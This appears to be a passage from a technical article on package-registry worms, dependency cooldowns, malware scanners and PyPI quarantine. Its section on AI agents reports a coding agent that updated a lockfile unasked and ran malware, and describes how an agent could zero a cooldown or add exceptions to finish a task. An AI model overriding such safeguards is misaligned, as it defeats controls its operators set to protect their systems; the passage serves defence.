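The logistic curve describes averages in a large outbreak. A package worm may have only a handful of victims in its first hours, so chance matters a lot. Sellke and colleagues therefore used a branching model, which counts infections by generation. The first victim is generation 0, the victims it infects are generation 1, and so on. If each victim infects R others on average, the expected number in generation n is R^n.

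For packages, each infection in the model is a publisher whose credentials the worm has used to publish infected releases. Victims who can't publish anything don't count as infections.

Suppose each infected publisher infects three more and the generation time is 30 minutes. Both numbers are invented, because too few victims have traced who infected them to estimate R for a real package worm. Three hours contain six generations, so the sixth generation has 3^6 = 729 new infections.

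Now suppose that half of all installers, spread evenly among publishers, refuse any release younger than the exposure window. By the time they would accept an infected release, the registry has removed it. Each infected publisher leads to only 1.5 more, and the sixth generation has 1.5^6, or about 11, infections.

If build servers and agents then cut the generation time to five minutes, three hours contain 36 generations. With the same R of 1.5, the last generation would in theory have 2.2 million infections. *Small World with High Risks* (Zimmermann, Staicu and colleagues, 2019) reports that npm had only 199,327 maintainers in April 2018. In a population of that size, the worm would run out of new victims well before the three hours ended, which is the same saturation that flattens the top of the logistic curve.

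If 70% of installers wait instead of 50%, R falls to 0.9 and each generation is smaller than the last. The expected total, including the first victim, is:

1 + R + R² + R³ + … = 1/(1 − R) = 1/0.1 = 10

The generation time doesn't appear in this formula. A faster worm reaches its ten victims sooner, but it doesn't get more of them.

| Share that waits | R | Generation time | New infections in the generation at 3 hours | Expected total by then |
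|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3 | 30 min | 729 | 1,093 |
| 50% | 1.5 | 30 min | 11 | 32 |
| 50% | 1.5 | 5 min | 2.2 million (saturation) | 6.6 million (saturation) |
| 70% | 0.9 | 30 min | 0.5 | 5 |
| 70% | 0.9 | 5 min | 0.02 | 10 |

If AI agents or build servers install infected releases sooner but change nothing else, they shorten the generation time. This makes a growing outbreak much worse, but it doesn't make a shrinking one grow. To do that, they would have to raise R, for example by holding more publishing credentials.

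Outbreaks with the same R can vary widely in size by chance. If the number of new infections per victim follows a Poisson distribution, the usual model for independent random events, about 42% of outbreaks that start from one victim with R = 1.5 die out by chance. With R = 0.9, every outbreak eventually dies out, but about 4% pass 50 infections first. The expected total grows in proportion to the number of first victims, so attackers who begin with 50 stolen publishing accounts would end up with about 500 on average at R = 0.9.

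Staniford and colleagues described a similar head start for internet worms. An attacker could skip the slow early phase of the worm's spread by preparing a list of 10,000 to 50,000 likely victims.

### Deadlines for a registry

We can use the same example to calculate how quickly a registry must act. Suppose the three new infections that each publisher causes are spread evenly over an hour, which gives the average of 30 minutes. If the registry removes a publisher's infected releases after 20 minutes, only one of the three infections happens, and R falls to 1. If it removes them sooner, the outbreak shrinks. If half of installers wait, the registry has 40 minutes instead of 20.

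With a generation time of five minutes, the infections are spread over ten minutes, and the registry has 3 minutes 20 seconds if nobody waits or 6 minutes 40 seconds if half do. The time npm spends scanning a release before anyone can install it doesn't count against the deadline. A response that needs a person to read a report and remove packages would almost certainly be too late.

Blocking every copy at once leaves more time. If each generation takes 30 minutes, the block must start within two hours when R is 3, or within four and a half hours when R is 1.5, to keep the expected total below 100 publishers. If each generation takes five minutes and R is 1.5, it must start within 45 minutes. In the ChainDrop attack, 43 minutes passed before anyone raised a public alarm.

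Sellke and colleagues proposed limiting the total number of new addresses a computer could contact over several weeks before someone checked it, a defence that doesn't depend on recognising the worm. With a limit of 10,000, a computer infected with Code Red would infect about 0.83 others on average. If ten computers were infected at the start, the total would stay below 150 in 95% of outbreaks, whether the worm was fast or slow. *Very Fast Containment of Scanning Worms* describes network hardware that could stop an infected computer after fewer than ten contact attempts.

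A registry could similarly limit how many packages one credential can update before a person has to confirm the rest. This wouldn't help much if the first few packages were very popular, but it would have slowed a worm that published infected versions of 17 Postman packages with one token.

### The share of installers that must wait

If a share c of installers waits long enough, R falls to R × (1 − c). The outbreak stops growing when this is 1 or less:

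R (1 − c) ≤ 1, so c ≥ 1 − 1/R

This critical share is the same as the threshold for herd immunity with a perfect vaccine.

| R if nobody waits | Critical share |
|---|---|
| 1.5 | 33% |
| 2 | 50% |
| 3 | 67% |
| 5 | 80% |
| 10 | 90% |
| 20 | 95% |

It's best to be well above the critical share. In the branching model, an outbreak with R exactly 1 eventually dies out, but its expected size is infinite. In the example with R = 3, the expected total is 10 infections at a share of 70% and 2.5 at 80%.

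The result depends on several assumptions:

- The installers that wait are a typical sample of those that could pass the worm on. If cautious companies wait and careless publishers don't, R falls by less than the formula predicts.
- The wait is longer than the exposure window of every infected release, including those published late in the attack. Some of Postman's packages stayed up for nearly 11 hours, so a three-hour wait wouldn't have been enough.
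- Somebody finds the malware even though fewer people install it. If nobody noticed an infected release until it ran on a victim's machine, waiting could simply delay the outbreak.
- The worm spreads only through new releases, and not also through planted project files like ChainDrop's.
- Generations don't overlap. In reality the quickest infections start causing others before the slow ones have happened. With three infections spread evenly over an hour, an outbreak grows about 17-fold an hour, rather than the ninefold that two separate generations would give. The critical share is the same, but the registry has less time to block every copy.

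The critical share matters for npm or PyPI as a whole. A single company can't do much to change R, but it can protect itself with a long enough cooldown, whatever everyone else does.

### When a few packages reach most users

All of these models assume uniform mixing, meaning that any victim is equally likely to infect any other. This was roughly true of Code Red, which picked addresses at random, but it isn't true of packages.

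Zimmermann and colleagues counted how many other npm packages depended on each package, directly or through other dependencies. In 2018, the average was about 230, which is a poor description of almost every package. Only about 24,500 of the 676,539 packages, fewer than 4%, had at least ten others depending on them, while each of the top five had between 134,774 and 166,086, or 20% to 25% of the registry.

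Reach is just as unequal among publishers. Each of 391 maintainers had packages that reached more than 10,000 others, and 20 maintainers together reached more than half of npm. More recent work suggests the pattern has continued. *Hidden Amplifiers* (2026) cites ms, a JavaScript package with only five methods and 829,914 dependents. *Structural and Connectivity Patterns in the Maven Central Software Dependency Network* (2025) found a similar structure in Maven Central, the main registry for Java, where a few heavily used packages connect very many little-used ones.

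An infected release could travel as far as these figures show, although lockfiles and version ranges would normally stop it sooner. An infected release of a very popular package can also do enormous damage without infecting a second publisher, because everyone who installs a package that depends on it may receive it. For such a package, the exposure window of the first infected release matters more than R.

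Outbreaks are also less predictable when some publishers infect many more others than the rest do. Suppose that 99 out of 100 publishers infect nobody and the other one infects 300, so the average is still R = 3. If the first victim is chosen at random, about 99% of outbreaks die out by chance and the remaining 1% are explosive. Only 6% would die out if the numbers followed a Poisson distribution with the same average. A series of worms that died out would therefore be weak evidence that the next one will too.

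Attackers don't choose their first victim at random, though, and large publishers may also be easier for a worm to reach because they run more builds and install more packages. If the publishers that infect 300 others were ten times as likely as the rest to be infected, they would make up about 9% of new victims instead of 1%. R would then be about 27 instead of 3, and the critical share would rise from 67% to 96%.

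The same inequality can help defenders. In this example, if the 1% of publishers who infect others all waited, the worm would stop, even if nobody else did. Real networks aren't that simple, but Zimmermann and colleagues also found that a small group matters most. They estimated that vetting about 140 of more than 150,000 maintainers would halve the average number of unvetted maintainers a package relies on, and that vetting the code of 300 packages would do the same for unvetted packages. They didn't simulate a worm, so these numbers can't be converted directly into a lower R. But the findings do suggest that a cooldown on the build servers of the largest publishers would slow a worm more than the same rule on thousands of laptops that have no publishing credentials.

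## Setting a cooldown: how long to wait before installing a new release

A cooldown only helps if it lasts longer than the exposure window. A few days is enough for most known attacks. Making every installer on a machine apply the cooldown is harder than choosing its length, especially when an AI agent chooses the commands.

### How an installer applies a cooldown

An installer with a cooldown ignores every version uploaded within the cooldown period. It then picks the newest remaining version that the project allows.

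Semgrep's *Feeling the heat from Malicious Packages?* (2026) illustrates this with invented releases of LiteLLM. A project uses version 1.80.2 and accepts any version below 2. Version 1.80.6 is three weeks old, and a malicious 1.80.8 came out yesterday. An update would normally install 1.80.8, but with a one-week cooldown it installs 1.80.6, so the project still gets an update.

The limit can be an age or a fixed date. With an age limit of seven days, a release from this Monday becomes available next Monday. A fixed date excludes everything uploaded after it, which lets a developer repeat an old build and get the same versions. It also keeps out all later malware until somebody moves the date, and moving it to today lets in malware uploaded this morning.

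pip accepted only dates at first and added ages in version 26.1, in April 2026. Willison tried the new option three days after releasing version 0.31 of a package called LLM. Asked for a version at least four days old, pip installed 0.30.

When no version is old enough, an installer with a strict cooldown installs nothing, while one with a loose cooldown accepts a younger version. pnpm, an alternative to the npm command-line program, has a loose one-day cooldown by default. According to the release notes for version 11.1.3, pnpm adds the younger version to the project's list of exceptions and continues. If the user sets the minimum age explicitly, even to one day, the cooldown becomes strict.

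This matters for agents because a brand-new package has no older version to fall back on. If an agent found a package name in faulty documentation and tried to install it minutes after an attacker registered that name, the loose rule would allow the installation and the strict rule would block it.

New releases can also bypass a cooldown through a lockfile. If an agent on a machine without a cooldown writes a new release into a shared lockfile, every machine with a cooldown could then install it, unless the installer checks the age of locked versions. Ruby's installer, Bundler, applies the age limit only when it chooses versions, so it doesn't check those already in the lockfile. pnpm used to do the same, but since version 11.1.3 it checks the lockfile again before downloading anything.

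### The choices in late 2026

daniakash.pages.dev's *Minimum Release Age is an Underrated Supply Chain Defense* reported in March 2026 that every package manager still installed new releases immediately by default. pnpm 11 then introduced its one-day default, which pnpm's announcement gives as 1,440 minutes. In the table, "none" means that there was no default wait in March.

| Tool | What it delays | Default wait | How users set it |
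|---|---|---|---|
| pnpm 11 and later | Installing npm packages | 1 day, loose | Minutes |
| npm | Installing npm packages | None | Days |
| Yarn | Installing npm packages | None | A duration, such as "7d" |
| Bun | Installing npm packages | None | Seconds |
| uv | Installing Python packages | None | An age or a date |
| pip | Installing Python packages | None | An age in days or a date |
| Dependabot | Proposing updates | 3 days | Days |
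| Renovate | Proposing updates | 3 days for npm packages, in its recommended settings | A duration |
| Snyk | Proposing upgrades | 21 days | Fixed |
| VS Code | Updating extensions automatically | 2 hours | Hours |

Dependabot, Renovate and Snyk only delay pull requests that propose an update. Dependabot's three-day default, introduced in July 2026, doesn't apply when an agent runs an install command. A project that uses Dependabot therefore still needs a cooldown in its installer.

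pnpm and Bun both call the setting `minimumReleaseAge`, but pnpm counts in minutes and Bun in seconds, so a value copied from one to the other sets the wrong cooldown. A week in pnpm is 10,080, but the same number in Bun gives a cooldown of 2 hours 48 minutes, which would have ended before npm removed the axios malware.

Support also depends on the programming language. Ruby's Bundler, Python's Poetry and Elixir's Hex have cooldowns, while the one in Rust's Cargo is still experimental. Go and PHP's Composer have only proposals, and Java's Maven and Gradle have no known plans for one. An agent that works in several languages can have a strict cooldown in one language and none in another.

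### How many projects use one

In *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (2026), Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues studied early use of Dependabot's cooldown, before it became the default. Among the 10,000 GitHub projects with the most stars, they found 1,462 with an active, working Dependabot configuration. By the end of April 2026, 135 of these (9%) had turned on a cooldown.

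Of the 244 general delays that projects had set, 157 were seven days, and the rest ranged from 2 to 42 days. Six projects later increased their delay, all from three or four days to seven.

This popularity is weak evidence that a week is the right length. Of the 75 adoptions made purely for security, 43 followed a warning from a linter, a program that checks files for known mistakes. The warning often came from zizmor, which by default flags any Dependabot cooldown shorter than seven days, so some projects probably chose a week to clear the warning. Tanaka and colleagues say their study doesn't show that either three or seven days is optimal.

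No project gave up its cooldown altogether. The few that removed it temporarily or from part of their configuration had technical problems, such as a setting that Dependabot didn't yet support.

### What each delay would have stopped

The engineer William Woodruff made an early and influential case for cooldowns in a November 2025 blog post, *We should all be using dependency cooldowns*. Woodruff looked at ten attacks and found that eight had exposure windows shorter than a week, so a seven-day cooldown would have stopped them. A 14-day cooldown would have stopped nine.

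GitHub's *The case for a cooldown* supports Dependabot's three-day default with a review of 21 incidents from 2018 to 2026, but doesn't name the review's author. The review almost certainly comes from the post on daniakash.pages.dev, which has the same number of incidents, covers the same years and includes the four attacks GitHub mentions.

That post tested a seven-day delay and concluded that it would have stopped 11 of the 21 incidents, reduced the exposure in two and made no difference in eight. Based on the post's rough attack durations, a three-day delay would have stopped 8 to 10. It would have missed one of the 11 attacks, which lasted about five days. It might also have missed one that lasted about three days and another for which the post gives only "days".

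The sample also mixes different kinds of incident. In three of the 11 attacks, which used the GitHub build steps Trivy, tj-actions and reviewdog, attackers pointed existing tags at malicious code. *Dependency cooldowns* notes for Trivy that this kind of attack needs no new version, so a cooldown on new versions doesn't catch it. Another five of the 21 incidents, including the SolarWinds breach and the Log4Shell flaw, weren't malicious package releases. Excluding these eight, a one-week cooldown would have stopped 8 of the remaining 13.

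*A Difference Without a Distinction* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) provides the most careful test. It reconstructs 12 attacks in which someone published malware with stolen credentials. The attacks involved 41 malicious releases, which stayed online for a median of 3.1 hours. A strict one-day cooldown would have kept out 36 of them, and a seven-day cooldown 40. A three-day cooldown would also have kept out 40, because those releases were all removed within two and a half days. The removal time of the remaining release is unknown.

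The 41 releases aren't independent, since one attack can produce many. The five releases that a one-day cooldown would not have stopped all came from two attacks, on eslint-config-prettier and @rspack/core, so it would have fully stopped the other 10 of the 12 attacks. The study also leaves out attackers who control a project's build process, as in the TanStack attack.

The table compares these results with 12 attacks whose times appear earlier: axios, both attacks on LiteLLM, telnyx, chalk and debug, Nx, Cline CLI, Shai-Hulud 2.0 at Postman, TanStack, Miasma at Red Hat, ChainDrop and XZ Utils.

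| Cooldown | 12 attacks timed earlier | 41 releases with stolen credentials | 21-incident review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 1 | At most 20 | 0 or 1 |
| 1 day | 11 | 36 | 7 |
| 3 days | 11 | 40 | 8 to 10 |
| 7 days | 11 | 40 | 11 |

The figure of 11 assumes that npm removed the last ChainDrop packages within a day. Some were still available after seven hours, and nobody has published when the last one was removed. XZ Utils is the attack that none of these delays would have stopped.

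Two hours is too short. It would have fully stopped only the October attack on LiteLLM, which lasted 1 hour 43 minutes on PyPI, though it would also have kept out most of the Red Hat packages. A company could wrongly conclude from published timelines that two hours is enough. *Feeling the heat from Malicious Packages?* (Dreizler, 2026) lists 40 minutes for the March attack on LiteLLM, but those releases stayed up for 2 hours 32 minutes. The 30 minutes it lists for TanStack is the time to the first alarm, not to removal.

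The first day of waiting gives the largest benefit, and waiting three days avoids most of the attacks that a one-day wait misses. Waiting a full week helps with only a handful more, such as the five-day one, but it leaves more time for a slow response, and Semgrep found that it caused developers little friction. Three days is a reasonable minimum for most machines, and a week suits those that hold publishing or cloud credentials, provided that urgent security fixes can skip the wait.

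All of these samples are skewed towards popular packages. A one-week cooldown would protect much less against malware in an obscure package, because that malware can stay up for months.

### Will attackers simply wait?

These counts come from attacks on people who mostly installed updates immediately. If everyone waited a week, attackers would have a reason to behave differently, so the counts don't show that a cooldown would stop 40 of the next 41 malicious releases.

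Datadog expects patient attackers to adapt to cooldowns by delaying their malware's execution until the waiting period is over, and notes that malware takes longer to discover when it doesn't run during installation. John Strand, a security company owner quoted by ReversingLabs, objects that cooldowns assume malicious activity will be obvious and immediate. The XZ Utils backdoor shows that it isn't always. *Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider* criticizes cooldowns for relying on other people getting hacked first.

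Dormancy also gives others time to detect the attack, though. The release has to sit in public for days while scanners check its code, and a maintainer whose account was stolen may notice a version they didn't publish. Socket's scanner flagged the malicious package plain-crypto-js before axios depended on it, so detection didn't require anyone to be compromised first.

A simple model shows when patience would pay. Suppose a share c of installers waits, and malware that does nothing suspicious has a probability p of surviving the wait undetected. An immediate attack can reach only the installers that don't wait, a share of 1 − c. A dormant one can reach everybody, but only if it survives, so its expected reach is p. Dormancy is the better choice when:

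p > 1 − c

If 10% of installers wait, dormant malware needs a better than 90% chance of going undetected through the wait to reach more of them than malware that acts immediately, but if 80% wait, it needs only a better than 20% chance. Cooldowns will therefore probably work less well as more people use them. There is little sign of this so far, since ChainDrop and the October attack on LiteLLM both began stealing credentials immediately, even though pnpm and Dependabot had already adopted default delays. But the lack of examples is weak evidence, because a successful dormant attack would not have been found yet.

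Publishing a clean version before the malicious one does little to help an attacker get past a cooldown, because a cooldown measures the age of each version separately. The axios attackers did this with plain-crypto-js, but the clean version wouldn't have made the malicious one any older. The tactic would work against a rule based only on when the package first appeared.

A version that looks clean but downloads its malicious part later is more dangerous, because it can be months old by then. A cooldown can't stop this if the download bypasses the package installer. In *Minimum release age is necessary, but not enough*, Reehals (2026) recommends running installations in a disposable environment that holds no credentials and can connect only to the registry. Reehals also suggests checking lockfiles every night against a database of known malware, since a release that looks clean when installed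 may turn out to be malicious a week later.

### Making the rule hold for AI agents

Developers can put the cooldown in the file of standing instructions that a coding agent reads, such as CLAUDE.md for Claude Code. Semgrep did this and found that new projects got cooldowns more consistently. But an instruction only influences what the model does and can't block a command.

GitGuardian's *Supply chain attacks every other morning* describes a case from the March attack on LiteLLM in which an AI coding agent decided by itself to update the lockfile of a machine-learning experiment. The update downloaded and ran the malware. The experiment was outside the systems that the company's security staff monitored, and the infection was noticed only because the machine was unusually busy. A cooldown set for the whole machine would have helped if the agent hadn't changed it, but one set only in the company's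 main projects would not have.

A machine-wide setting protects projects that nobody has configured, including those an agent has just created. For uv, the environment variable UV_EXCLUDE_NEWER also covers tools installed outside any project. Dreizler sets it in .zshrc, which the zsh shell reads only in interactive sessions, so an editor opened from the desktop or an agent running in the background may run without it. Putting the setting in the installer's own machine-wide configuration or in the environment that starts the agent is safer.

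An agent can still override most machine-wide settings. According to its documentation, pnpm reads settings from the command line, environment variables and the project's own file, as well as from the global file. The documentation lists some settings that a project's file may not change, and the cooldown isn't among them. An agent could set the cooldown to zero to get past an error message, and a repository downloaded from a stranger could already have it set to zero.

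A company proxy between the machines and the public registry is harder to get around, because it can hide recent versions from every installer, whatever settings the agent uses. The network must also block direct connections to public registries. GitGuardian warns that an agent may fetch packages from a public index even where the company normally uses a private mirror.

Several further measures limit what an agent can change:

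- Run the agent under an account that can't edit the machine-wide configuration or the proxy's rules.
- Require a person's approval for any code change that shortens a cooldown or adds an exception. Semgrep lets developers manage their own exceptions, which is reasonable for people, but an agent may add one just to finish its task.
- Set pnpm's age explicitly, so that the rule is strict, and run agents without an interactive terminal. In a terminal, pnpm asks whether to make an exception for the young versions, and the agent could answer yes. Without one, it stops with an error.
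- Write exceptions for one exact version or with a date. Santos-Grueiro gives an example from another pnpm safety rule, which blocked the genuine axios 0.30.3. A user who responded by exempting all of axios would also have let in the attackers' 0.30.4.

The rule also has to cover every route by which an agent takes in code:

- Transitive dependencies. An engineer quoted by ReversingLabs says that cooldowns apply only to packages a user explicitly installs. That isn't true of pnpm or Bundler, which check transitive dependencies too, but it can be true of a bot that delays only the updates it proposes.
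- One-off runners and tool servers. The LiteLLM malware reached the FutureSearch laptop through uvx, outside the engineer's project, so a setting in the project's file would have missed it.
- Skills. Any package that a skill installs should come through the same proxy. A script that it downloads straight from a website won't.
- Editor extensions. VS Code's delay applies only to automatic updates. New installations and the manual Update button bypass it, and so do extensions from Microsoft, GitHub and OpenAI. Administrators can lengthen the delay for all their machines, but they need a separate list of approved extensions to cover new installations.
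- Build steps on CI servers. These should name an exact commit, not a movable tag. Even then, an update bot can propose moving to a malicious commit. StepSecurity's chief executive warned in a LinkedIn post, quoted by ReversingLabs, that this had happened in the Trivy attack and that projects had merged the changes.
- The installer and the agent program. pnpm now applies the cooldown when it updates itself. An agent with its own updater needs a separate rule.

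### Testing with a harmless package

A cooldown can be set in a configuration file and still not work. A company can test it with two small, harmless packages that it publishes on the public registry, ideally one pair for each language its agents use.

1. Publish version 1.0.0 of the first package and wait until it is older than the cooldown. Then publish 1.0.1.
2. Ask the agent to install the package without naming a version. It should get 1.0.0.
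3. Ask for exactly 1.0.1. The installation should fail.
4. Publish the second package for the first time and ask for it immediately. This should also fail, because no version is old enough. If it succeeds, the rule is loose.
5. Have a local test project depend on something that needs the first package, and check that the transitive installation also gets 1.0.0.
6. Repeat the tests through uvx or npx, a tool server, a skill and a CI job.
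7. Set the cooldown to zero on the command line and ask for 1.0.1 again. The installer may now allow it, but the proxy should refuse.
8. Try again when 1.0.1 is older than the cooldown. It should install, which shows that the limit slides forward and isn't a forgotten fixed date.

The test needs a machine with an empty cache, or the installer may reuse a file from an earlier test. It is also worth repeating after every major installer upgrade, because settings can stop working without an error. InfoQ (2026) reports that pnpm 11 no longer reads environment variables that begin with npm_config_. A company that had set a seven-day cooldown through one of these variables would have dropped to the loose one-day default.

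### How cooldowns fail, and the signs

| Failure | Sign | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong unit | Releases arrive after minutes, or hardly anything installs | Write the intended length next to the number, then test it |
| Misspelled or outdated setting | Releases from the last hour arrive as usual | Check the current manual, then test |
| Installer too old to know the setting | Two machines choose different versions for the same project | Require a minimum installer version |
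| Loose rule | The list of exceptions grows without anyone editing it | Set the age explicitly |
| Setting that an update bot doesn't support | The bot stops proposing updates altogether | Remove the setting until the bot supports it |
| Private registry that also mirrors public packages | Young public packages arrive after someone exempts the registry | Exempt internal packages by name |
| Manual installation | The log shows young releases although the bot's delay works | Apply the rule in the installer and at the proxy |

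Small configuration mistakes are easy to miss. Tanaka and colleagues found a project that had written "default: 4" where Dependabot expects "default-days: 4". The file appeared to set a four-day cooldown, but Dependabot applied none. Agents can make similar mistakes, because language models' knowledge of these settings is often out of date. Semgrep has its agent read the current documentation before changing anything.

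Timestamps can also be misleading. For build steps on GitHub, Dependabot measures age from the date of the commit, not the date of the release. If a maintainer releases a 100-day-old commit today, it passes a seven-day cooldown immediately. An attacker could also falsify the date, because whoever creates a commit can choose its date.

New files can be added to a PyPI release for 14 days, so a tool that measured the release's age from its first file would let through a malicious file added on day eight. The installer or proxy should check the upload time of the exact file it will download. Some private registries don't provide upload times, so the cooldown can't work there without an exception or a fixed list of versions. Mixing up time zones can use up most of a cooldown that lasts only a few hours.

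A cooldown can also make builds fail when it is working correctly. Classmethod's *pnpm v11 minimumReleaseAge Causes Dependabot CI Failures* describes builds that failed because of caniuse-lite, a transitive dependency with a new version almost every day. Dependabot's updates could include a version younger than pnpm's minimum age. Typically, such builds fail one day and pass the next with no change to the code. Giving the bot and the installer the same delay won't always fix this, because the bot may not check transitive dependencies. Setting pnpm's minimum age to zero fixes it quickly but removes the protection from every other package. Waiting a day, or exempting that one version of caniuse-lite, keeps the other packages protected.

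## Finding malware during the wait: scanners, registry quarantine and upload queues

A cooldown only helps if somebody finds the malware before the wait is over. Security companies do much of the searching by scanning new releases, and they sell the results. A package's maintainers sometimes notice a version they didn't publish, and users sometimes notice their machines behaving strangely. Registry staff mostly check what others report, because they have little time to search themselves. PyPI had only one full-time safety engineer while new packages rose from about 8,000 to 24,000 a month, according to bernat.tech's *PyCon US 2026 Packaging Summit Recap* (2026).

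### How a scanner tells malware from ordinary code

Harmless and malicious packages call the same functions. In JavaScript, child_process.exec runs a command, which might compile the package or give an attacker control of the machine. A scanner can easily see that a package runs commands, but it has to infer why. There are four main methods:

- Static analysis reads the code without running it. The simplest tools search for suspicious words. Better ones trace where data goes, for example from a file of passwords to a network request.
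- Dynamic analysis runs the package in a sandbox and records what it does.
- Machine learning compares the package with patterns found in earlier malware and in harmless packages.
- A language model reads the code and judges its purpose, sometimes after looking up similar malware.

The poisoned telnyx package shows how malware can evade the first two. *TeamPCP Strikes Again* (Raj and Misal, 2026) describes how the security company Endor Labs ran the package in a sandbox and at first saw no contact with the attackers' server. The malware had started a separate process, and the sandbox shut down before that process connected. The researchers saw the connection by keeping the sandbox open for another 60 seconds. Reading the package's code would not have revealed the whole attack either, because it contained only a small loader that downloaded the password-stealing program.

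### Eleven scanners, one set of packages

*How Effective Are NPM Malicious Package Detectors?* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 scanners on 6,420 malicious releases and 7,288 popular, harmless packages from npm. The table shows six of the scanners. The last column is calculated from the study's figures for how many alarms were correct.

| Scanner | Method | Malware caught | Harmless packages flagged |
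|---|---|---|---|
| IntelGuard | Language model that looks up known malware | 93.8% | 1.5% |
| GuardDog | Static analysis that traces data | 89.9% | 2.5% |
| ProfMal | Machine learning on the package's behaviour | 77.5% | 1.7% |
| GENIE | Static analysis with strict rules | 46.1% | 0.1% |
| SocketAI | Language model alone | 44.4% | 0.7% |
| Packj, without a sandbox | Static analysis that flags any sensitive function | 98.7% | 85.5% |

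Packj caught nearly all the malware because it flagged nearly everything it scanned. GENIE, by contrast, flagged very little. One of its rules for detecting data theft requires at least three kinds of system information to go to the same web address, so it misses malware that sends only one or two.

IntelGuard and SocketAI used the same language model, GPT-4.1 mini, but IntelGuard caught more than twice as much malware. IntelGuard compared each piece of code with examples drawn from over 8,000 reports on past threats. SocketAI told the model to challenge its own suspicions, which often made it abandon correct ones. The researchers tested their own reconstruction of SocketAI, based on a published method, so its score is weak evidence of how well the company Socket's commercial scanner performs.

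With a false-alarm rate of 1.5%, a larger share of IntelGuard's alarms would be false on npm than in the test, because nearly half the test packages were malicious and almost all real releases are harmless. Suppose that 100 (an invented number) of the 30,000 packages published on npm each day contain malware. IntelGuard would catch 94 of them and also flag about 440 harmless ones, so more than four in five alarms would be false. The real false-alarm rate might be somewhat lower, because popular packages set off more false alarms than randomly chosen ones.

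Combining two scanners can reduce missed malware or false alarms, but not both. If a package is flagged when either GuardDog or IntelGuard detects a problem, the pair catches 97.4% of the malware and flags about 3.5% of harmless packages, or over 1,000 a day on npm. If both must flag a package, they catch 86.3% of the malware and flag 0.4% of harmless packages, or about 120 a day. A registry could reasonably use the looser rule to hold a release for a few hours and the stricter one to block it without waiting for human review.

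Guo and colleagues suggest saving money by running GuardDog on every package and asking a language model to check only the ones GuardDog flags. The model would then never check malware that GuardDog misses. Because both tools would have to flag a package, this setup would catch 86% of the malware, not 97%.

Scanning speed is not the main obstacle, because people checking several hundred alarms a day would take far longer than either scanner. GuardDog took 2.55 seconds per package, so one computer could scan about 1,400 packages an hour, slightly more than npm receives on average. SocketAI took 146 seconds per package, so npm would need more than 50 computers to keep up.

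### What the test says about the next attack

The scores for the best two scanners, GuardDog and IntelGuard, may be too high. The experts who confirmed which packages were malicious used GuardDog and another scanner, OSSGadget, to find the suspicious code, so the test could favour malware that GuardDog recognises. IntelGuard's library of past threats may also describe some of the malware in the test.

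The test malware was often crude, too. Many of the packages were copies of the same malware under different names, and 80% made no attempt to hide from scanners. Guo and colleagues think attackers didn't try to hide their malware because npm didn't scan releases before publication. npm now does, so attackers have more reason to hide it. When malware used tricks to resist analysis, the scanners caught it only 53% of the time on average.

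Scanners based on machine learning also became less effective over time. ProfMal caught 90% of the malware from 2021 but 66% of the malware from 2023. The newer malware was simpler, often little more than a single command, and looked more like ordinary code. IntelGuard stayed above 91% throughout that period.

None of this shows how likely a scanner is to catch the next poisoned release of a popular package, where a few malicious lines sit among thousands of genuine ones. In telnyx, they were in a file of 7,825 lines. But a scanner can also compare such a release with the previous version or with the public source code. Endor Labs found that telnyx's malicious code was missing from the project's GitHub repository. Checking against the repository would not have exposed keyv, because the attackers put their code there first.

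### PyPI's quarantine, step by step

Once someone finds malware, the registry has to stop people from installing it. PyPI used to be able to do this only by deleting the whole project, which was almost impossible to reverse. In August 2024 it began using quarantine, which it can lift if the report turns out to be wrong.

1. Somebody reports the project. Anyone logged in to PyPI can use a "Report project as malware" button, introduced in PyPI's *Malware Reporting Evolved* (2024). The form asks for an explanation and a link to the suspicious lines, according to PyPI's *Reporting a security issue*. Trusted reporters, who are mostly security researchers, can send reports directly from their own software.
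2. PyPI attaches the report to its record of the project, release or file.
3. An administrator quarantines the project, or PyPI's software does it automatically when trusted reporters have given the case enough weight.
4. The project disappears from the index that installers read, and its owner can't change it. This is stricter than yanking, the usual way to withdraw a faulty release, because installers can still fetch a yanked version.
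5. An administrator investigates, then either restores the project or deletes it.

PyPI's *Project Quarantine* (2024) proposed that two reports, at least one of them trusted, should be enough to trigger step 3 automatically. PyPI had such a trigger by March 2026, but its report on the LiteLLM and telnyx attacks left the exact rule for a later post.

Since 2025, PyPI's index has also marked quarantined projects so that installers and mirrors can detect them, according to PyPI (2025). A company that stores its own copies of packages should check this status, or it may keep serving a malicious file it saved earlier.

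By the end of 2024, administrators had quarantined about 140 projects and restored only one. That project's owner had broken PyPI's rules by disguising the code, and corrected this when asked. So few mistakes suggest that PyPI could reasonably quarantine projects sooner, on weaker evidence. But people made these decisions, mostly about new packages with few users, and an automatic rule could make more errors.

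Mistakenly quarantining a popular package would do much more damage, because quarantine blocks every version. HackerNoon reported at the time of the March attack that nobody could download even the old, safe releases of LiteLLM. PyPI had foreseen this problem in 2024 but put off building a quarantine for single releases because it expected such cases to be rare.

In 2025, PyPI handled 92% of malware reports within a day and took up to four days on the hardest (PyPI, 2025). A one-day cooldown could therefore end before PyPI had dealt with the slowest 8%, even if someone reported the malware immediately. This is another reason to wait about three days.

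### Why automatic quarantine was slower for telnyx

PyPI's software quarantined telnyx 1 hour 57 minutes after the first report, while people quarantined LiteLLM after 1 hour 12 minutes. PyPI doesn't explain the difference. The software probably took longer because it had to wait for enough credible reports, which came in slowly for telnyx.

LiteLLM had about 100 times as many downloads as telnyx, and its malware overloaded at least one machine. PyPI received 13 reports from worried users. The telnyx malware let the package work normally, so users had little reason to complain. The malware's first version didn't run because of a typo, and the attackers published a working one 16 minutes later.

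The time of day probably mattered as well. The first LiteLLM report came just before 8 a.m. on the US East Coast, and the first telnyx report at about 1:30 a.m. Automatic quarantine is meant for nights and weekends, but when the trusted reporters are asleep too, it can act only if their scanners send reports automatically.

Some warnings may also have gone to the wrong place. Endor Labs told telnyx's maintainers through a GitHub issue within three hours of the upload. That could have helped the maintainers, but a GitHub issue doesn't count towards PyPI's trigger.

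Telnyx (2026), the company behind the package, says the malicious versions were in quarantine "by 10:13 UTC", more than two and a half hours after the time from PyPI's figures. Both times can be correct if 10:13 is when the company checked. As with LiteLLM, PyPI's figure is better for measuring the exposure window.

We can't tell from these two cases whether software or people act faster, because a person might have taken until morning to deal with telnyx. PyPI could speed up the automatic route by letting one reporter with an excellent record trigger a short hold. But a single mistaken or hacked reporter could then take a package like LiteLLM offline for everyone.

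### Do cooldowns depend on other people getting hacked?

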